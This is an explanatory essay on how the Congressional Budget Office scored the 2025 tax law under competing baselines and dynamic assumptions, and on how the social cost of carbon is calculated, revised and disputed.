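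A score is the difference between budget projections with and without the bill. The projection without the bill is called the baseline. CBO usually assumes in its baseline that existing laws generally stay in force and that temporary tax cuts expire on schedule. CBO and JCT estimate each provision's effect on the budget in each year, accounting for changes in people's behaviour and interactions between provisions, and add up the effects over ten years.

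For example, the 2025 law exempts some tips from income tax until the end of 2028. Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers would otherwise pay 12 percent tax on $40 billion of these tips a year. If nobody changes their behaviour, the exemption costs $4.8 billion a year. But some employers will probably shift some of their staff's pay from wages to tips. If $5 billion of wages becomes tips, the government loses another $0.6 billion a year, bringing the total to $5.4 billion a year, or $21.6 billion over four years. The remaining six years add nothing to the score because tips would be taxable then even without the law.

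This is a "conventional" score. It allows for changes in behaviour, but it assumes that the economy stays the same size, and it leaves out interest on the extra debt. A "dynamic" score includes the effects of changes in growth and interest rates. In its yearly transparency report, CBO (2026) describes its estimates as the middle of a range of possible outcomes.

### Two baselines for one law

Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, so CBO's usual baseline included a large tax rise in 2026, and cancelling that rise counted as a cost. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee chose a different baseline, in which 26 provisions of the 2017 law continued. Against that baseline, CBO (2025) estimated that the Senate's draft of 27 June would reduce deficits by $508 billion. The final law differed from that draft, and CBO scored it against both baselines. Accounting Today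 gives the figures for the second.

| Version | Baseline | Revenue | Spending | Deficits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, 27 June | 2017 tax cuts continue | −829 | −1,336 | −508 |
| Law, 4 July | 2017 tax cuts continue | −849 | −1,215 | −366 |
| Law, 4 July | Existing law | −4,486 | −1,091 | +3,394 |

All figures are in billions of dollars for 2025–2034. The spending figure in the second row follows from the other two in that row.

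The last two rows differ by $3,760 billion, which is the cost of continuing the 26 provisions. The two official figures for the law are therefore linked by one addition:

−366 + 3,760 = 3,394

Nearly all of the difference is revenue, but about $124 billion is spending, presumably because some tax credits go to people who owe no tax and the government counts those payments as spending.

The same step turns the Senate draft's saving of $508 billion into a cost of about $3.25 trillion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, reaches the same total in *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*. It counts about $4.45 trillion of tax cuts and $0.3 trillion of new spending, less $1.5 trillion of spending cuts.

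The choice of baseline had legal consequences. The senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee asked CBO whether the draft's largest part, which contained the tax cuts and the changes to Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), would increase deficits by more than $1.5 trillion, and whether it would increase them after 2034. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025) reports that it would do both when measured against the usual baseline. It would do neither when measured against the Senate's baseline. Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass by a simple majority, but senators can object to one that increases deficits after the budget period, so supporters had a strong reason to prefer the Senate's baseline.

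That baseline has some merit. A family whose tax rate is the same in 2026 as in 2025 won't feel that it has received a tax cut. CBO's usual baseline also departs from existing law in places, because the rules require CBO to assume that some large spending programmes, such as food aid, will continue after their legal authority runs out.

Critics of the Senate's baseline object that it can permanently hide part of a tax cut's cost. The 2025 score included only the first four years of the tips exemption, for example. If Congress extended the exemption in 2028 using a baseline that assumed it would continue, the extension would show no cost, and no score would ever include the later years. Reason, a libertarian magazine, compares this to arguing that next month's rent costs nothing because it's the same as this month's. CRFB's *What's In the One Big Beautiful Bill Act?* estimates that the law's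 cost with interest would rise to $5.5 trillion through 2034 if its temporary provisions became permanent.

The Senate's treatment wasn't consistent either. According to Penn Wharton Budget Model's *President Trump-Signed Reconciliation Bill*, the official estimates compared some changes with existing law and others with existing policy.

The American Action Forum reports that CBO projects federal debt will reach 127 percent of GDP by the end of 2034 with the law in force. That projection is the same under either baseline. The $3.4 trillion figure seems more useful to a legislator deciding whether to allow this much borrowing, because without the law taxes would have risen and the government would have borrowed less.

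### From adding up to judging

The easiest check, which a reader can do in ten minutes, is to add up CBO's table. Its eleven lines, ten for individual committees' parts of the law and one for interactions between them, add up to exactly $3,394,444 million. The ten yearly totals add up to $12 million less. Rounding the yearly figures to the nearest million could explain only about $5 million of that gap, so the rest probably comes from rounding individual provisions earlier on.

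It takes longer to match the estimates to the law. JCT's line-by-line table for the version the Senate passed, *Estimated Revenue Effects Relative to the Present Law Baseline*, lists $1,144 million in revenue from "Extension and modification of limitation on wagering losses". To understand that line, a reader has to find the provision in the law and know the old rule. Gamblers could previously deduct their losses up to the amount of their winnings, but from 2026 they can deduct only 90 percent of them. Someone who wins $100,000 and loses $100,000 will owe tax on $10,000. A tax lawyer could go through the whole table like this in a few days and might find a missing provision or a wrong starting date. But the lawyer couldn't tell whether $1,144 million was a good estimate, since that depends on how much gamblers lose and how many of them will stop reporting their winnings.

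Outsiders can run the code for only some of the models. CBO has 25 public code repositories, and many of the models it lists have narrow uses, such as projecting oil sales from the national reserve. It also publishes the model it uses to estimate how taxes affect investment. But most of the law's cost comes from tax provisions, which JCT estimated, and JCT's main model for individual taxes relies on confidential tax returns. Several groups have built similar models with public data, but if their answers differ from JCT's, they may not be able to find out why.

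Assumptions about behaviour are harder to check than code. CBO (2026) explains that its estimate of the law's economic effects started from a 4 percent increase in the amount of work done by people subject to new work requirements for food aid. That figure comes largely from a study of childless adults in Virginia, which compared those just under 50, the age at which the requirements then ended, with those just over it. The new requirements also cover some parents, and CBO lowered its figure slightly to allow for this and other differences. A checker would have to judge whether the study was sound and whether people near 50 in Virginia are a good guide to parents elsewhere. Job training researchers have argued over the first question for decades, and answering the second may require new evidence.

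A baseline is a choice about what to compare, so no amount of work can show which one is correct. A checker can find out which baseline an estimate uses, and this takes only a minute if the estimate states it clearly. For the 2025 law, the choice of baseline changes the estimated cost by $3,760 billion.

### Growth, interest and the range of dynamic scores

Supporters of the law also objected to the conventional score. Fortune (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other Republicans thought CBO gave too little weight to the growth the bill would create.

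CBO published a dynamic estimate of the final law in February 2026. According to CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, the law raises output by an average of 0.7 percent, and the resulting tax revenue and other effects of growth reduce deficits by $280 billion through 2034. But interest rates also rise, which adds $405 billion to the cost of the government's debt. On balance, economic feedback makes the law $125 billion more expensive.

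CRFB compares this with estimates from other groups. The Tax Policy Center is a Washington research group, the Tax Foundation is a think tank that favours lower taxes, and the Penn Wharton and Yale models come from universities. The Council of Economic Advisers works for the president.

| Modeller | Effect of feedback on deficits through 2034 | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | −$2,100 billion | – |
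| Tax Foundation | −$1,000 billion | +0.7% in the long run |
| Tax Policy Center | +$100 billion | +0.5% |
| CBO | +$125 billion | +0.7% on average |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | +$420 billion, without interest | – |
| Budget Lab at Yale | +$1,600 billion | −0.2% |

CBO and the Tax Foundation expect about the same increase in output, but feedback adds to the law's cost in CBO's estimate and saves a trillion dollars in the Tax Foundation's. Part of the difference arises because, as CRFB points out, the Tax Foundation leaves out the effect of government debt on interest rates and growth. Without its $405 billion of extra interest, CBO's estimate would show a saving of $280 billion, which still leaves about $720 billion of the gap unexplained. Some of that may be because the Tax Foundation modelled only the law's main tax provisions.

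The highest and lowest estimates are harder to trace to specific assumptions. Yale's model projects a fall in output, so it must estimate more damage from debt than CBO does, or less benefit from lower taxes. CRFB calls the White House estimate "far outside of the mainstream" but doesn't name the assumption responsible.

CBO's working paper clearly states its assumption that, in the long run, each extra percentage point in the ratio of debt to GDP raises the interest rate on ten-year government bonds by almost 0.02 percentage points. CRFB estimates that the law will raise the debt ratio by about 10 points by 2034, which implies that the interest rate will eventually rise by nearly 0.2 points. CBO projects a rise of 0.14 points for 2034, which is plausible because the effect takes several years to build up.

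This model-relative check shows that the interest rate roughly follows from the model, but not that 0.02 is the right number. If the true figure were 0.03, the law would eventually raise rates by another 0.1 percentage points. Federal debt is nearly $31 trillion in CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), so refinancing all of it at the higher rate would add about $31 billion a year in interest. That is more than the whole benefit from growth in CBO's estimate, which averages $28 billion a year.

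The short-term effects are even less certain. CBO's central estimate is that an extra dollar of demand raises output by a total of $1.15 over the first year, with a range from $0.38 to $1.90. Careful readers could apply the published formulas correctly and still get different answers, depending on which estimate they used.

### What waiting can and can't settle

Each year CBO compares its projections of spending and revenue for the previous year with the actual results, and it also publishes longer studies of its record on deficits, debt and the economy. The code for one of these reviews is public, so outsiders can rerun it. The reviews measure how well CBO predicts the whole budget, but they can't show whether it scored a particular law correctly, because that would require knowing what would have happened without the law.

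CBO has re-estimated the law since it passed, but not by waiting to see its effects. The new headline figure, in CBO (2026)'s February outlook, is $4.7 trillion, which may look like a large upward revision from $3.4 trillion. In fact CBO's view of the law's direct effects on taxes and spending has hardly changed. The increase comes from counting different things:

- Interest on the extra debt adds $0.7 trillion, for a total of $4.1 trillion.
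- Moving the ten-year period from 2025–2034 to 2026–2035 brings the total to $4.5 trillion, because the law had little effect on the deficit in 2025.
- Economic feedback brings it to $4.7 trillion.

Actual deficits won't show whether CBO's estimate of the law's cost was right either. In CBO's July 2025 score, the law adds $487 billion to the 2026 deficit. But CBO's February 2026 forecast of that year's deficit was only about $100 billion higher than its January 2025 forecast, made before the law. Other policies had also changed, so the difference doesn't mean that CBO overestimated the cost almost fivefold. For 2026–2035, CBO estimates that higher tariffs reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion and that the administration's immigration actions increase them by $0.5 trillion. Together with the law's $4.7 trillion, these would raise deficits by $2.2 trillion, but the projected total rose by only $1.4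 trillion, so other changes must have reduced it by about $0.8 trillion.

Judging the official cost estimate of the 2017 tax cuts by later revenue has the same problem. Revenue can exceed a forecast because the tax cuts cost less than expected or because prices rose faster than expected. High inflation after the pandemic raised wages and profits, and therefore tax receipts, and would have done so under the old tax rates too.

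Congress may also change the law again before a prediction can be checked. Under a 2010 law, a bill that increases deficits can trigger automatic spending cuts. According to House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit*, these would include half a trillion dollars of cuts to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The cuts didn't happen because, according to the White House (2026), a later law reset to zero the running totals that trigger them. Their absence doesn't refute a prediction of what would happen if Congress did nothing.

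Waiting is more useful for individual provisions. Nobody could claim the tips exemption before 2025, so tax returns will show how much income people exempt under it, and researchers can compare that with what JCT expected. They'll still have to estimate how much of the income would otherwise have been wages. New work requirements for Medicaid are due to begin by the end of 2026, and if some states start earlier than others, researchers can compare employment and insurance coverage between them. Such studies could improve the assumptions behind the next score. In *One Big Beautiful Bill*, Gale, Page and colleagues likewise expect the law's effects to become clearer as evidence accumulates. But adding up good estimates for a few provisions won't produce a verified total, because the total also depends on growth and interest rates, which respond to the law as a whole.

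### Why a shared model can still be useful

Congress often needs to know which of two bills costs more, and a model can get this right even if both estimates are wrong. Suppose two tax plans would cost $100 billion and $150 billion, but the official model overstates every cost by 20 percent. It would estimate $120 billion and $180 billion, and the second plan would still come out 50 percent more expensive than the first. If each party used its own model, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the plans or from the models.

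CBO published 779 cost estimates in 2025 and describes its baseline as a benchmark for much of its other work (CBO, 2026). To keep the many drafts of the 2025 law comparable, it agreed with Congress's budget committees to ignore court decisions and administrative actions after 10 April. The baseline was therefore somewhat out of date by July, because it left out later changes to tariffs. But Congress could compare the costs of the House's version ($2.4 trillion), the Senate's draft (about $3.25 trillion) and the final law ($3.4 trillion) on the same basis.

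*Top Moments* (House Budget Committee, 2025) reports that committee members pressed CBO's director at a November 2025 hearing on the benefits of an independent audit and the need for more timely baseline updates. An audit could examine code and data that outsiders can't see. More frequent updates would make each score more realistic, but they would also make it harder to compare a bill scored in March with one scored in June.

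The defence works only if the model's errors are similar for different bills. If the model overstates the cost of the first tax plan by 60 percent, at $160 billion instead of $100 billion, and correctly puts the second at $150 billion, the first will look more expensive and Congress may choose the wrong one. CBO might, for instance, understand income tax rates better than work requirements, because it has more experience with tax rates.

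Comparing the costs of two bills also requires measuring them against the same baseline. Larger tax credits for health insurance were due to expire at the end of 2025, like many of the 2017 tax cuts. When Democrats asked what it would cost to make the credits permanent and reverse parts of the new law, CBO answered that this would increase deficits. Extending the tax cuts cost nothing on the Senate's baseline, so the difference between the two answers reflects the baselines more than the policies.

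## The social cost of carbon, a number that follows from its assumptions

CBO's estimate of the 2025 tax law covers ten years, but the social cost of carbon requires a projection over centuries because a ton of carbon dioxide emitted today will keep warming the planet for that long. Bledsoe, Homrighausen and Detrich (2024), in *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, quote the definition used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): "the monetary value of the net harm to society" from emitting one more metric ton in a given year.

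According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), federal agencies have used estimates of the social cost of carbon since 2008 to calculate the benefits of cutting emissions. Suppose a rule would cut emissions by 10 million tons a year and cost power companies $1 billion a year, or $100 per ton. If a ton does $51 of harm, the benefit is $510 million and the rule isn't worth its cost. If a ton does $190 of harm, the benefit is $1.9 billion, nearly twice the cost. The US government adopted the $51 value in 2021, and EPA adopted the $190 value in 2023.

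### From one ton to a dollar figure

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon with an integrated assessment model, which joins a simple model of the climate to a simple model of the economy. They run it twice, once as a baseline and once with slightly higher emissions in one year. Each run has the same steps:

1. The modeller projects population, economic growth and technology, often as far as 2300, and works out the emissions that would result.
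2. The climate part of the model turns emissions into a rise in temperature.
3. A "damage function" turns the temperature into losses, such as flooded coasts and poorer harvests.
4. The modeller subtracts one run's losses from the other's, converts each year's difference into today's money, and adds up the years.

With round numbers, a pocket calculator can do all of this. Suppose a trillion tons of carbon dioxide warm the planet by half a degree, a degree of warming costs 2 percent of world output, and output is $100 trillion a year. A degree then costs $2 trillion a year, and one ton, which adds half a trillionth of a degree, costs $1 a year. If that loss starts next year and grows by 1 percent a year with the economy, forever, then

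social cost of carbon = $1 / (discount rate − 1%)

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future money loses value. The estimated social cost of carbon is $100 at a discount rate of 2 percent, $50 at 3 percent and about $17 at 7 percent. If a degree of warming cost 20 percent of output instead of 2 percent, each estimate would be ten times as large. A reader can check the division in seconds, but, as with CBO's interest rates, this only shows that the result follows from the model's assumptions.

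The US government's first estimates averaged the results of three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, explains that damage in DICE depends on the squares of the temperature and the sea level, so doubling the warming roughly quadruples the loss. In FUND and PAGE, damage also depends on things like income and technology. At 4°C of warming, the loss is about 4 percent of world output in DICE and PAGE, and about 1 percent in FUND.

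### What future damage is worth today

At a discount rate of 2 percent, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $138 today, because $138 invested at 2 percent would grow to $1,000 by then. At 3 percent it is worth $52, and at 7 percent only $1.15. A government using the 7 percent rate would spend almost nothing to prevent harm a century away, even if it were certain the harm would come.

Economists often derive the rate from the Ramsey rule:

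r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The first term, ρ, is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. The parameter η describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

With ρ at 0.5 percent, η at 1 and growth at 1.5 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent. Raising η to 2 raises the rate to 3.5 percent and reduces the present value of the $1,000 of damage from $138 to $32.

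Growth is an empirical question, although nobody can check a forecast for the next century until the century is over. The value of ρ is an ethical choice about whether a child born in 2126 should count for less than one born today. η involves both kinds of question. Researchers can study how much people will pay to avoid risks to their own income, but whether a government should weigh the incomes of different generations the same way is an ethical choice.

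Some economists prefer to base the discount rate on the interest rates that savers accept. Applying those rates to people who haven't been born still takes an ethical judgment, even though the method looks more objective. Few financial markets extend more than about 30 years ahead.

EPA's newer estimates use "dynamic discounting", which Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* describes as linking the discount rate to the growth of consumption. In a simulated future with slow growth, people are poorer and the discount rate is lower, so the same damage counts for more.

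### How the official US figure changed

The table lists the main values for a ton of carbon dioxide.

| When | Value per ton | Damage counted | Main discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $21 | Worldwide | 3% |
| From 2017 | Single digits | US only | 3% and 7% |
| From 2021 | $51 | Worldwide | 3% |
| 2023 (EPA) | $190 | Worldwide | 2% |
| From 2025 | None | – | – |

A federal working group produced the first figure in 2009 (Ackerman and Munitz, 2011, *Climate damages in the FUND model*). Updates to the three models had raised it considerably by 2017. The first Trump administration then kept the models but counted only damage inside the United States, and added results at a 7 percent discount rate. In 2021 the Biden administration brought back the earlier worldwide figure, adjusted for inflation, as an interim value of $51. New evidence about the climate had little to do with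 either the fall in 2017 or the rise in 2021.

The increase to $190 had several causes. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* attributes it largely to the lower discount rate and better science. EPA replaced all four parts of the calculation, and its 2022 draft, EPA (2022), reports results for three different damage functions. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* shows how much the discount rate matters in the final estimates:

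| Year of emission | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

At a discount rate of 2.5 percent, the figure for 2020 would have been $120 instead of $190. The last half percentage point of the cut in the rate therefore accounts for about half of the increase from $51. Resources for the Future defends the cut partly on the empirical ground that market interest rates had fallen since the government settled on 3 percent in 2003.

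National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) objects that EPA assumed less than a third of the emissions in the earlier projections, yet got a value for 2050 of $310 instead of $85. A lower discount rate and larger damage per degree can outweigh lower emissions, so this is not a contradiction. But the article's complaint that EPA never broke down the increase by cause is fair. Any breakdown would depend on the order in which the assumptions are changed, as with the debt spreadsheet, but it would have shown readers which assumptions to examine first.

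In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May the White House's acting regulatory chief, Clark (2025), told agencies in the memo *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* that they would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Chemnick (2025) reports in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the memo revoked the $190 figure.

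Clark's reason is that the uncertainties are too great. He lists eight, including future growth, population, technology, the economic effects of warming and the discount rate, which are all inputs to the models. He has a point that a doubtful dollar figure can look as solid as a well-measured cost listed beside it. But an agency that leaves climate damage out of its dollar total gets the same result as one that values the damage at zero, and uncertainty about whether a ton does $50 or $500 of harm doesn't justify choosing zero.

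In February 2026, EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with its vehicle emission standards, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026). E&E News' *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding* reports that an agency analysis for that step ignored the climate effects of scrapping the vehicle rules, whereas the first Trump administration had applied a low social cost of carbon.

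On 14 September 2026 EPA also repealed the limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions, which it said would save the industry more than $300 billion. It proposed a rule to stop future administrations from regulating these emissions, and expects to finish that rule in 2027 (*EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants*, The Korea Times, 2026). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued to block the repeal, according to its staff in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026).

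### A formula that could divide by zero

Outsiders can find some errors in these models without knowing the right discount rate or the true cost of warming. Frank Ackerman and Charles Munitz found one in FUND, which Richard Tol and David Anthoff developed. With the federal working group's assumptions, FUND's central estimate was only $6 a ton. To find out why, Ackerman and Munitz added software switches that turned parts of the model on and off (*Climate damages in the FUND model*, 2012).

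FUND divides damage into 15 categories. The switches showed that the model projected a net benefit for farming, which offset most of the damage in the other categories. The benefit came mainly from the assumption that extra carbon dioxide makes crops grow faster.

Ackerman and Munitz also found that the formula linking temperature to crop yields could come close to dividing by zero. A simplified version shows how. Suppose a modeller wants yields to rise with warming up to some best temperature and then fall, and wants the change to be A percent at 3°C of warming. If b is the best temperature, in degrees above today's, this formula does the job:

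change in yield at T degrees = A × (T² − 2bT) / (9 − 6b)

When b is 1.5, the bottom of the fraction is zero. A curve of this shape that peaks at 1.5°C has to be back at its starting point by 3°C, so no amount of stretching can make it pass through, say, −5 percent there. Values close to 1.5 cause trouble as well. With A at −5 percent, the formula gives these changes in yield for 1.5°C of warming:

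- b = 1: a rise of about 1 percent
- b = 1.49: a rise of 185 percent
- b = 1.51: a fall of 190 percent, which is impossible

FUND draws its best temperatures at random and averages the results of many runs, so a few draws near the forbidden value could dominate the average. Ackerman and Munitz report that draws near that value were among the likely ones. The draws also varied far too widely. Their 95 percent range extended from 17°C below current temperatures to 17°C above.

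Anyone with the formula can confirm the first problem with a little algebra and no knowledge of farming. A checker would need to rerun the model and record the draws to learn how much the problem distorted the $6 figure. Neither check would show how warming affects harvests.

Tol answered a later critique by the same two researchers in *Debating climate economics*. He said that their concerns weren't new, that they had drawn attention to FUND's strengths rather than its weaknesses, and that they were repeating old mistakes. Although the two sides still disagreed about how good the model was, he ended with a few improvements to FUND that their criticism had prompted.

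### Where the damage function comes from

In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck objected more broadly that the damage function has almost no basis in theory or data. Economic theory doesn't show what shape it should have, and nobody has observed a modern economy with 4°C of warming. Modellers therefore pick a convenient formula and choose its numbers to give a result that seems reasonable. He concluded that these models give policymakers a false sense of precision and are almost useless for setting a carbon price.

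The history of the first estimates supports him. William Nordhaus, who built DICE and later won a Nobel prize, called the damage from warming "terra incognita". The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs* reports that he eventually estimated that 3°C of warming would cut world output by 1 to 2 percent, and that in 1991 he called this estimate an "informed hunch".

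More data from today's climate won't necessarily show which damage formula is right. Suppose one modeller puts the loss, as a percentage of output, at 0.25 × T², where T is warming in °C, and another adds 0.001 × T⁷. At 1.5°C the formulas give 0.56 and 0.58 percent, a difference no economist could measure. At 4°C they give 4 and 20 percent.

The choice between such formulas matters less if the discount rate is high, because 4°C of warming would come late in the century or afterwards. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (2022) points out that, because of discounting, moderate warming affects the social cost of carbon more than severe warming does. But this only moves part of the dispute from the damage function to the discount rate. Pindyck was mainly worried about catastrophes and suggested asking experts directly how likely they are.

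Having many estimates doesn't answer his objection either. *Meta-emulation* (2025) counts 14,152 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, of which only 579 assume that climate change directly affects the economy's growth rate. This matters because a one-off loss of 1 percent is still 1 percent after a century, while annual growth that is 0.1 percentage points lower leaves income about 9 percent lower by then. The other estimates could agree partly because they all leave out this effect.

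The best defence of the models is that critics can dispute their assumptions one at a time. Even Pielke (2026), in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*, grants that a reader can see from one of Nordhaus's damage functions what Nordhaus thinks will happen to farms, coasts and energy use. The same openness let Ackerman and Munitz trace FUND's low figure to its assumptions about crops. An official who rejects all such models still has to decide whether to spend $100 to prevent a ton of emissions, and that decision implies a value for the ton with no stated reasons behind it.

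This defence works better for assumptions a modeller has written down than for missing ones. If a model has no category for some kind of damage, it effectively counts that damage as zero. Even EPA's values are underestimates, according to the site that publishes them, because they omit many important harms.

### Twelve hundred dollars a ton

Another way to answer Pindyck is to estimate the total damage from historical data instead of adding up damage sector by sector. Bilal and Känzig (2024) do this in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*. Their revised version of January 2026 puts the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a ton, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $399 to $2,015.

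Most earlier studies, like the retracted one that depended on Uzbekistan's data, compared places that had different weather in the same year. Suppose a globally hot year brings storms and droughts that cut output by 5 percent everywhere, and a country that is unusually hot itself loses another 1 percent. A comparison between countries measures only the 1 percent, because every country lost the other 5. Bilal and Känzig therefore looked at how world output changed after years when global temperature was unexpectedly high.

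In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, an unexpected rise in global temperature, scaled up to 1°C, lowered output per person by as much as 14 percent after six years, with a confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent. About half of the extra warmth faded within a few years. The estimates imply that a permanent 1°C rise would lower output by more than 20 percent. When the analysis used each country's own temperature instead, the welfare loss was about 3 percent and the social cost of carbon was $149, and neither was statistically significant.

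The headline figure depends on the other assumptions too. Discount rates near 1 percent raise it above $2,500, and doubling or halving the climate's sensitivity to emissions moves it between $600 and $2,400. In an earlier draft, Bilal and Känzig gave $1,065, and a version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* on a Stanford website gives $1,367. Both drafts put the loss from a degree of warming at 12 percent. The estimated loss has since grown by more than two thirds while the social cost has stayed in the same range, so other parts of the calculation must have changed.

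The main weakness of the method is that there is only one global temperature each year, so 60 years provide only 60 observations. Anything else that affected the whole world in a hot year, such as a jump in the oil price, could distort the result. Bilal and Känzig allowed for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and report similar results in several periods and after leaving out El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

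Finbar Curtin and Matthew Burgess, whose reanalysis of climate damage studies came up earlier, disagree. Pielke reports in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* that they found the results sensitive to El Niño, to the choice of period and to the way of filtering out long-run trends. Other researchers could settle much of this by rerunning both analyses. Curtin and Burgess's main objection would be harder to resolve. They argue that a brief warm spell may not affect an economy the way decades of gradual warming do. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that their conversion assumes it does, but say that earlier studies relied on the same assumption.

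*Quantifying climate damages when regions trade* (Astier, Barrows and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem that affects both approaches. If heat ruins the French harvest, Spanish farmers may sell more grain, or Spanish factories may lose French customers. Either way, researchers can no longer use Spain to estimate what would have happened to France without the heat. Heat in any of 173 countries can affect all of them, so there are 173² = 29,929 possible effects to estimate, far more than the data allow. Every method has to assume most of these away, and Astier and colleagues consider the usual assumptions unrealistic and hard to test.

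They replaced them with a standard model of trade and found that each degree of warming lowers world output by 4.6 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent in most earlier studies. They also tested the methods on simulated economies where they knew the true damage. Country comparisons usually underestimated the damage, while the global method could err in either direction. Their own method was accurate on average, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the simulated economies seem to have followed the same trade model. In the pocket calculation above, a loss of 4.6 percent per degree would give a social cost of $230 at a 2 percent discount rate, and a loss of 20 percent would give $1,000.

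### When the exact figure doesn't matter

For some decisions, a government only needs to know whether the social cost of carbon is above a certain price. Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of $80 for each ton that US climate policies prevent. Such policies are worthwhile whether a ton does $149 or $1,200 of harm, so a legislator who accepts both figures as possible doesn't have to choose between them.

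That holds only if the legislator counts damage everywhere. If only harm to Americans counts, Bilal and Känzig calculate that the benefit falls below $80 a ton with the conventional estimate but stays above it with theirs. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that their 2024 draft put the figure for the United States alone at $211. A legislator who counts only American damage therefore has to decide which estimate to believe before approving the policy.
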